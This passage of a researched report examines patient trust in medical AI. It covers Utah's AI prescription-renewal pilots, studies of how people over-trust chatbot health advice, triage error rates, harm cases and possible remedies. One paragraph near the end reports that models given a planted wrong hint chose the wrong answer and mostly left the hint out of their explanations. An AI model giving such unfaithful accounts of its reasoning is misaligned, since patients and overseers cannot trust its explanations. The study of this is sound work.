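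The agreement, published by the Utah Office of AI Policy, relaxes the physician's review in three phases.

| Phase | Patients | Physician's review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month, afterwards |

Doctronic must reach these numbers and also convince the state that the system is safe before it can move on. After seven months, physicians were still approving every renewal, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

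### The first five months

In May 2026, the state published results from the pilot's first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician, for example when the patient needed new lab tests. The table applies the published percentages to 100 requests.

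| What the software did | What the physician thought | Requests out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | Agreed | 66 |
| Recommended renewal | Wanted more information | 6 |
| Passed the case to a physician | Agreed that this was appropriate | 19 |
| Passed the case to a physician | Thought the software was too cautious | 9 |

When a physician wanted more information before approving a renewal, a second physician reviewed the case. At least one physician approved 97% of the renewals the software recommended. This test is lenient because the second physician saw only cases the first had not approved, so the second review could only raise the approval rate. All the reviewers worked for Doctronic, although the state has since begun an independent review.

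Neither news report gives the number of patients, but Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small. A pilot that small could easily miss a rare but serious mistake. In roughly the first three months, neither the company nor the public reported a serious safety incident to the Utah Office of AI Policy.

The results show how often physicians agreed with the software, but not how much patients trusted it. More relevant data should come from phase 2, when Doctronic must report how often patients ask for a human, and phase 3, when it must survey their satisfaction. The requests for a human will be especially informative because they show what patients do when they can easily take back some control.

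The main evidence so far about patients' reactions comes from Doctronic itself. Matt Pavelle, one of its founders, told Fierce Healthcare that repeat use was "off the charts", but gave no figures. He explained that many people came back almost immediately to renew a second or third medicine. The first renewal evidently did not put them off, but someone who renews three medicines in one evening counts as returning twice before she knows whether anything has gone wrong. It would be stronger evidence if patients returned three months later, when the new supply had run out and they had had time to see a doctor instead.

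### The licensing board's objection

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned of the pilot only after it was available to patients. They argued that every renewal calls for clinical judgment, because the dose may need adjusting or the patient may have developed side effects. A patient who keeps renewing without an assessment could stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

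The state refused the next day. In its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce replied that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a physician was checking every renewal. It invited the board to examine the results and help assess future proposals, but complained that the board should have agreed on its letter in a public meeting.

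The reply addressed the risk to patients in April better than it addressed the board's main worry. Phase 1 is fairly safe because a physician approves every order, but the pilot is meant to find out whether the software can work without that approval. For the later phases, the state said Doctronic would have to demonstrate safety before each one began.

In May, the Utah Office of AI Policy proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list. It also wanted the software to ask patients on blood thinners about bleeding before each renewal and refer anyone who reported bleeding to a physician. The Office said it was responding to concerns from members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards. It has since set up a joint working group with the medical board.

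Another objection is that the patient misses a doctor's visit. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) points out that physicians use the end of a prescription to bring patients in and check for other problems. A patient who renews her blood-pressure tablets by chatbot may be delighted to skip this visit, but she also loses the chance for a doctor to notice something she didn't know to ask about. She can't easily take this loss into account because she doesn't know what the doctor would have found.

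Patients may also have given up legal protection without noticing. The Office found that Doctronic's terms of service said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The Office proposed that neither term should apply to renewals in the pilot. Most people presumably skip such terms, so a patient could have agreed to them while assuming that the company would be liable for its mistakes as a doctor would.

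### A first prescription for acne

In October 2026, Utah went further by approving Nolla Health's acne service, an AI pilot that issues initial prescriptions. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* in the trade publication Becker's Hospital Review, reported that the service starts at $4.99 a month and has three stages of physician review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

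A Doctronic patient already has a diagnosis and a drug that a clinician chose. A Nolla patient may have neither, so she hands over more of the decision, but the danger is lower because the software can prescribe only treatments that go on the skin. This restriction is a sensible way to test such a system, but it limits what the pilot can show about trust, because someone who lets software choose an acne cream might not let it choose a heart drug.

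The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from disclaiming liability for harm from its software, so these patients do not face the problem that the Office found in Doctronic's terms. Nolla may not sell their data, but it may advertise products to them during the service if it clearly labels the advertisements and discloses any sponsorship. A patient who has just described her skin might find an advertisement for a face wash useful, or might wonder whether the company has her interests at heart.

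### Eye screening on the spot

Two earlier cases give a better idea of how much convenience can change what patients do. People with diabetes need regular eye checks because the disease can damage the retina without causing symptoms, but many never make the separate trip to an eye doctor. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial that randomly assigned 164 people aged 8 to 21 to two groups. One group had an autonomous AI eye exam during a visit to their diabetes clinic. The other received a referral to an eye doctor and information about why the exam mattered.

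Within six months, all 81 people in the AI group had completed an exam, compared with 22% of the 83 who received a referral. This difference is weak evidence about trust, because families in the AI group had already agreed to join the study and were in the building with the camera, while the others had to book an appointment and travel. Separating the appeal of the machine from that of the location would have required a third group, with the same camera in the same clinic but a human reading the pictures.

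Patients' behavior after a worrying result is more informative. The AI found a possible problem in 25 people, and 16 of them (64%) then saw an eye doctor, so most families took the warning seriously. The other nine may have doubted the result, or they may have had the same trouble with travel and appointments as the group given referrals.

The gain was much smaller in ordinary practice. *Autonomous artificial intelligence for diabetic eye disease increases access and health equity in underserved populations* (Huang, Channa and colleagues, 2024) covers adults with diabetes at Johns Hopkins primary care clinics. Between 2019 and 2021, the share of patients who had an eye exam rose by 7.6 percentage points more at clinics that introduced the AI than at clinics that did not. Outside a trial, staff have to remember to offer the exam and patients have to find time for it, even when the camera is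 on site.

### Asking for therapy without speaking to anyone

In England, people can refer themselves for talking therapy on the National Health Service without seeing a doctor first. *Closing the accessibility gap to mental health treatment with a personalized self-referral chatbot* (Habicht, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2024) examines a chatbot made by Limbic that asks people about their symptoms and sends the referral. The study covered about 129,400 patients at 28 services. Referrals rose by 15% at services that introduced the chatbot and by 6% at similar services that did not.

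Referrals rose most among minority groups, by 179% among non-binary people and by 29% among people from ethnic minorities. Non-binary people are a small group, so a modest number of extra referrals produces a large percentage increase. In their feedback, people mentioned not having to talk to a human and said the chatbot helped them see that they needed treatment.

The services were not randomly assigned, so those that bought the chatbot may have been trying harder to attract patients in other ways. Several of the researchers also worked for Limbic. But the explanation is plausible, since people often report stigmatised behaviour more readily to a computer than to an interviewer.

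These patients gave up human contact only at the start. The chatbot referred them to a service where a human would assess and treat them, so they did not have to trust it with their therapy. Someone who wants to see a person might use a machine to get there without an awkward first conversation.

More recent research on chatbots in American health systems suggests something similar. In interviews that Brodeur and colleagues cite, some patients, particularly those from groups that have historically distrusted the health system, said they trusted a chatbot more because it was convenient and they didn't feel judged. Brodeur and colleagues also cite a study in which patients especially liked using a chatbot for administrative or sensitive tasks.

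### Three reasons for the same click

A patient may use a machine clinician because she trusts it, because she has no good alternative, or because she believes a doctor oversees it. The record of her use looks the same in each case. These reasons would lead to different behaviour only if her circumstances changed.

| Why she uses the chatbot | If a doctor could see her tomorrow | If she learned that no doctor checks the orders |
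|---|---|---|
| She trusts the software | She might still use it | She would still use it |
| She has no good alternative | She would see the doctor | She would probably still use it |
| She relies on the doctor behind it | She might still use it | She would stop |

Some of Doctronic's patients probably use it partly because they lack alternatives. The Utah Office of AI Policy cites an estimate that 22% of adults in the state have no primary care provider. If these adults are more likely than others to renew prescriptions by chatbot, high use could reflect a shortage of doctors more than approval of the software. The Office says it does not know how people who choose the service differ from those who don't.

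A patient whose tablets are about to run out doesn't always have to use a chatbot. Utah lets pharmacists give an emergency refill without the prescriber's permission, for 30 days or for the quantity they last dispensed, if the drug is not a controlled substance. A patient who knows this has time to find a doctor, so her choice of the chatbot is better evidence of her preferences. Many patients presumably don't know about the rule.

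It is even harder to tell how many patients rely on the doctor behind the software, because they may not know what the doctor does. In July 2026, Doctronic told visitors to its website that a physician did not need to approve each renewal. At about the same time, its founder told Fierce Healthcare that doctors were still involved. A patient who had read the website might think she was trusting the software alone, unless she had also read on the state's page that a physician had to authorise her order. Unless someone asks patients who they think checks their renewals, we can't tell from the number of renewals how many of them trust autonomous AI.

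Usage records also leave out most people who decided against using the service. Doctronic can count patients who start a renewal and give up, but not those who read about the service and called their doctor instead. The state plans to record why patients refuse to share their medical records. This would help a little by separating those who object over privacy from those who have no previous doctor or have technical problems, but it would not cover anyone who never opened the chatbot.

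When Utah's pilot moves from phase 1 to phase 2, a physician will no longer approve renewals in advance, while the software, the questions and the list of drugs could stay the same. If Doctronic clearly told patients about the change, a fall in use or a rise in requests for a human would suggest that many of them had been relying on the physician. The state could strengthen the comparison by introducing the change in some counties before others, so that the effects of a new price or a burst of publicity were not mistaken for effects of the change. It could also compare counties where patients wait days for a doctor with those where they wait weeks. If use were higher where waits were longer, access would partly explain why patients use the chatbot. Patients who still chose it where doctors were easy to see would be the most likely to prefer it.

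## When trust was misplaced or broken

A record of use shows that a patient relied on a machine, but not whether she was right to. To judge that, researchers have to compare people's trust or decisions with the quality of the advice.

### Trusting a poor answer

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, tested whether people can tell good medical advice from bad. They took 150 patient questions that doctors had answered on the website HealthTap and had GPT-3, an early language model, answer them too. Based on ratings by four physicians, they classed 56% of GPT-3's answers as high accuracy and 44% as low.

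In one experiment, 98 people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right about half the time, no better than chance, and were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. In another, 96 people rated answers without knowing who had written them.

| Who wrote the answer | Called it valid | Trustworthiness (1 to 5) | Would follow the advice (1 to 5) |
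|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| GPT-3, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| GPT-3, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |

People trusted GPT-3's better answers only 0.2 points more than its worse ones, so their trust had poor resolution in Lee and See's terms. The differences in their willingness to follow the advice could have been due to chance.

It is less clear that people trusted the worse answers too much. An answer counted as low accuracy even if one physician called it accurate and the other three said "maybe". The four physicians also knew that an AI had written the answers. When six other physicians rated the doctors' and GPT-3's answers without knowing the source, they found no significant difference in accuracy. Some of the "low-accuracy" answers may therefore have been about as good as the doctors', in which case people were right to trust them equally.

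Newer models make fewer mistakes, but those that remain may be no easier to spot. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated answers from GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 30 questions from an online forum. The physicians rated the models differently, while the laypeople rated all three favourably. The sample of ten laypeople is too small to be conclusive.

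### Knowledgeable chatbots, poor decisions

In a trial that Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford published in 2026, people made decisions instead of rating answers. Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods* (2026) reports that 1,298 people in Britain read medical scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding on the brain, and tried to work out what was wrong and what to do. Some used a chatbot based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the rest used their usual sources, such as a search engine or the National Health Service website.

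| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the chatbots | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than people without one.

Over-trust explains only part of this. Participants often left out details the chatbot needed. One described a stiff neck, sensitivity to light and the "worst headache ever", and the chatbot correctly told them to go to hospital. Another, given the same scenario, wrote of a "terrible" headache, and the chatbot advised lying down in a dark room. Other participants misunderstood the advice or ignored it, according to Daily Sabah's *AI chatbots no better than traditional sources for health advice*. Someone who ignores correct advice may be trusting the chatbot too little.

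Even when given the full scenario, the chatbots themselves chose the right course of action only 56.3% of the time, so a participant who passed on every detail and followed the chatbot's advice would still have been wrong more than 40% of the time.

The participants were not ill, and someone who actually has the worst headache of her life may be more likely to say so. Stronger models have also replaced the three used in the trial. The Oxford team plans to repeat the study over time, which should show whether better models lead to better decisions. So far, the retests with 2026 models have mostly left out human users.

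### Why error rates vary so much

The best-known of these retests concerns emergencies. Ramaswamy and colleagues had reported that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, recommended less urgent care than the patient needed in 52% of emergencies. In *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*, Riddle (2026) reports that an OpenAI spokesperson objected that the study did not reflect how people use ChatGPT. Ramaswamy's team had made the AI choose one of four levels of urgency and forbidden it to ask questions.

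Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, ran the original cases through six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The 52% came from only four cases, each in 16 variations, and the retest used one version of each case.

| How the researchers presented the case | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|
| The original exam-style question | 17% |
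| A message in a patient's words, with a one-letter answer | 21% |
| A message in a patient's words, with an answer in ordinary prose | 50% |

The last format most resembles real use, and it had the worst result. But in all of those failures, the model had told the patient to see a doctor the same day. The scale had no same-day level, so the answer counted as "within 24 to 48 hours" instead of "emergency department now". Same-day care may still be too slow for a severe asthma attack, but it is very different from telling the patient to stay at home.

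In 60% of the prose answers, the model advised more urgent care if the patient found or reported another sign. This advice is safe only if the patient checks for the sign and acts on it, and the Oxford participants often failed at this kind of exchange.

Other error rates in the news need similarly careful reading. Before a conference in June 2026, Penn State's *Calling Doctor GPT* reported that chatbots had answered health questions with 76% accuracy, and put their error rate at roughly double that of human physicians. The study, *Dr. GPT Will See You Now, but Should It?* (Mingole, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025), used 212 answers that 34 people had submitted to a university contest. The answers came from GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a small version of Llama 3, all outdated by the time of the announcement. The contest also offered a prize for the answer most likely to cause harm, which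 gave some people a reason to provoke mistakes. Nine physicians graded the answers but did not write any for comparison.

CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* reports a worse result, but the researchers designed their questions to push chatbots towards misinformation. Such questions are useful for finding weaknesses, but they are a poor way to estimate how often an ordinary patient gets bad advice.

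### What single cases can show

Real cases of harm can't be used to work out the missing rate either. OpenAI says that more than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about health. If one in a million of them were seriously harmed by following an answer, there would be 40 cases a day, enough for a constant supply of alarming stories, even though the risk to each person would be tiny. Doctors may also miss many cases because patients don't mention the chatbot, and they don't usually write case reports about patients who got good advice and recovered.

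A case can show how the harm came about and where someone might have prevented it. The three cases below each involve a different kind of control: over the medical decision, over contact with a human, and over the use of personal data.

### The man who replaced his salt

Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk (2025), in *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence*, describe a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department because he thought his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating and had tried to escape, and the hospital held him involuntarily. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, more than 200 times the upper limit of normal. He spent three weeks in hospital and recovered.

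The man had studied nutrition at college. After reading about the harm that table salt (sodium chloride) can do, he decided to experiment by cutting chloride out of his diet. He consulted ChatGPT and recalled reading in its answer that bromide can replace chloride, which is true for some purposes, such as cleaning, but not for eating. He then bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of salt for three months.

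His doctors never saw the conversation, so they could not tell what he had asked or what warnings he had received. When they asked GPT-3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide and a note that the context mattered, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* states that the chatbot suggested the swap to the patient, but the case report does not establish this.

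It is also unclear how much the man trusted ChatGPT. The experiment was his own idea, and he might have found bromide through a search engine. But the case suggests that an answer can be accurate in one context and dangerous in another. A pharmacist would probably have asked what the salt was for. No one saw his plan before he tried it. At first he told the hospital he was taking no medicines or supplements, which made the cause harder to find.

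### The doctor on the screen

In March 2019, 78-year-old Ernest Quintana was in intensive care in Fremont, California, with chronic lung disease. CBS News' *Fremont Kaiser Patient Told He's Dying Via Tele-Robot Doctor Visit* (2019) reports that a robot with a video screen rolled into his room at night, and a doctor on the screen told him he would probably die within days. His granddaughter, who was with him, had expected a routine visit. He was hard of hearing in one ear and the robot couldn't reach his other side, so she had to repeat the news to him.

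A human doctor did all the talking through the robot, which made no medical decision. The patient's family already knew he was dying, and their reported complaints did not dispute the prognosis. His daughter said that giving such news "should be done by a human being and not a machine". The hospital objected to the word "robot" because this was a live conversation with a physician. It said the visit followed earlier in-person visits and was not used to deliver the original diagnosis, but it regretted falling short of the family's expectations.

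The case shows that a medium can damage trust even when the medical information is correct, but it is not evidence about trust in AI. In the Boston emergency department, most patients were satisfied with being interviewed by a clinician on a robot's screen, but those interviews were about their symptoms. A palliative care specialist told CBS News that video visits can be warm and intimate, and that some doctors lack compassion in person too.

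Video let a small hospital offer specialists around the clock, which can benefit patients. But unlike someone who opens a chatbot, Quintana and his family had not chosen to hear this news that way. The hospital could have asked them first, or had someone at the bedside repeat what the doctor said.

### Records for a kidney alert

In September 2015, the Royal Free, a hospital trust in London, agreed to let Google DeepMind process about 1.6 million partial patient records to test a system for detecting sudden kidney injury. The records contained identifiable information about people who had come for treatment in the previous five years, according to Inside Privacy's *UK Hospital DeepMind Trial Failed to Comply with UK Data Protection Law*.

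The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law in the UK, ruled in July 2017 that the Royal Free had broken the law. The hospital had not adequately told patients that it would use their data in the test, according to the ICO's *Royal Free* (2017). The ICO asked the hospital to sign an undertaking to change its practices.

Andrew Prismall, a Royal Free patient, sued Google and DeepMind in 2022 on behalf of all 1.6 million people. The High Court threw out the claim in 2023, and the Court of Appeal dismissed his appeal in December 2024 (Claims Journal, 2024). Morrison Foerster's *All Class, No Action* explains that not everyone in the group had a realistic prospect of showing a reasonable expectation of privacy in the records. The judgment did not reverse the regulator's finding, so a hospital can break data protection law on a large scale without patients being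 able to win a case as a group.

Patients had no chance to weigh the exchange. Under the privacy calculus, they might have accepted it, because better detection of kidney injury could save lives. As with care.data, contextual integrity explains the objection better, because the records went from a hospital to a technology company. Neither the ruling nor the lawsuit measured patients' trust, so they don't show how many of the 1.6 million felt betrayed or whether any avoided the hospital afterwards.

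### Do the remedies work?

To calibrate trust, a remedy has to make patients trust good advice more than bad. A remedy that lowers trust in all advice would reduce over-trust but also lead patients to ignore correct advice.

In their third experiment, Shekar and colleagues told people that a doctor, an AI, or a doctor with AI had written the answers. People trusted GPT-3's high-accuracy answers less when the label said AI than when it said doctor. For the low-accuracy answers, the label made no significant difference. The AI label therefore seems to have reduced trust where trust was most justified. Only about a third of the 100 participants saw each label, so the experiment could have missed a small effect on the low-accuracy answers.

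A chatbot's expressions of uncertainty could work better if it sounded unsure mainly when it was likely to be wrong, but none of the experiments described here tested this or compared the same advice with and without a warning. GPT-3.5's remark that context matters when replacing chloride suggests that a vague caveat is not enough. Saying that sodium bromide is poisonous to eat would have been far more useful.

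A chatbot's explanation can leave out the real reason for its answer. Afolabi and colleagues gave three models exam questions along with a hint that named a wrong answer as correct. The models chose the wrong answer 74% to 85% of the time, and ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations. If a patient's own guess works like a hint, she may mistake the chatbot's agreement for independent confirmation.

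The best-tested remedy is for the chatbot to ask questions before it answers, which Bean also recommends. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 users of a Fitbit app to discuss their real symptoms with one of five versions of a Google chatbot. One version let the user lead, as most chatbots do, and the other four interviewed the user. The four interviewing versions were about 28% more accurate on average. An answer counted as accurate if its five possible diagnoses included the one the user reported getting from a clinician. Interviews that followed the standard questions taught to doctors were not significantly more accurate than those in which the AI chose its own.

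This addresses the problem of missing details, but the study scored the chatbot's diagnoses without tracking what people did next, so it can't show whether they understood the advice or went to hospital when they should have.

Current chatbots don't reliably ask patients questions before giving advice. For *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026), Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues sent scripted messages from four imaginary patients to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in July 2026. In 9 of 12 conversations, the model gave self-care advice before the patient had answered any question. When the researchers added an instruction to ask first, this happened in none of the conversations. In 10 of the 12 conversations with the instruction, the model also wrote a summary that the patient could read to a clinician, compared with none before.

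However, the models could ask more questions and still miss the right one. One imaginary patient was vomiting and suspected food poisoning, and only later mentioned having diabetes and skipping insulin, which can be fatal. None of the three models asked about long-term illness or medicines in its first reply without the instruction, and one did with it. The test was small, with one run for each combination of patient, model and instruction.

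Prompts to see a doctor are a common safeguard, and Live Science reports that OpenAI was training its products to give them. They might have helped the man who ate bromide, if he had followed them. But many people who ask a chatbot about their health never follow up with a professional, and these studies did not test whether a prompt changes that. The woman in Utah turned to a chatbot because the wait for a doctor was three weeks, so a general suggestion to see one would add little. If the chatbot said she needed to be seen that day, and gave the reason and a place to go, she would at least know the problem was urgent.

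Asking patients to check the advice themselves also has limits. In a survey by Yun and Bickmore (2025), about half of the 63 people who had used chatbots for health information followed the advice, and about a fifth cross-checked it. Both rates were lower than for search engines or health websites. People were apparently more cautious about acting on a chatbot's answer, but they did not check it more often.

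A doctor's check makes a machine's advice safer only if the doctor notices the mistakes. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 questions about skin conditions using a language model. The researchers did not tell them that some of its answers and citations were wrong. They found that the model made the physicians more accurate but also led them to rely on it when they should not have. Patients who accept a machine because a doctor oversees it may therefore be trusting both the machine and the doctor's check too much.
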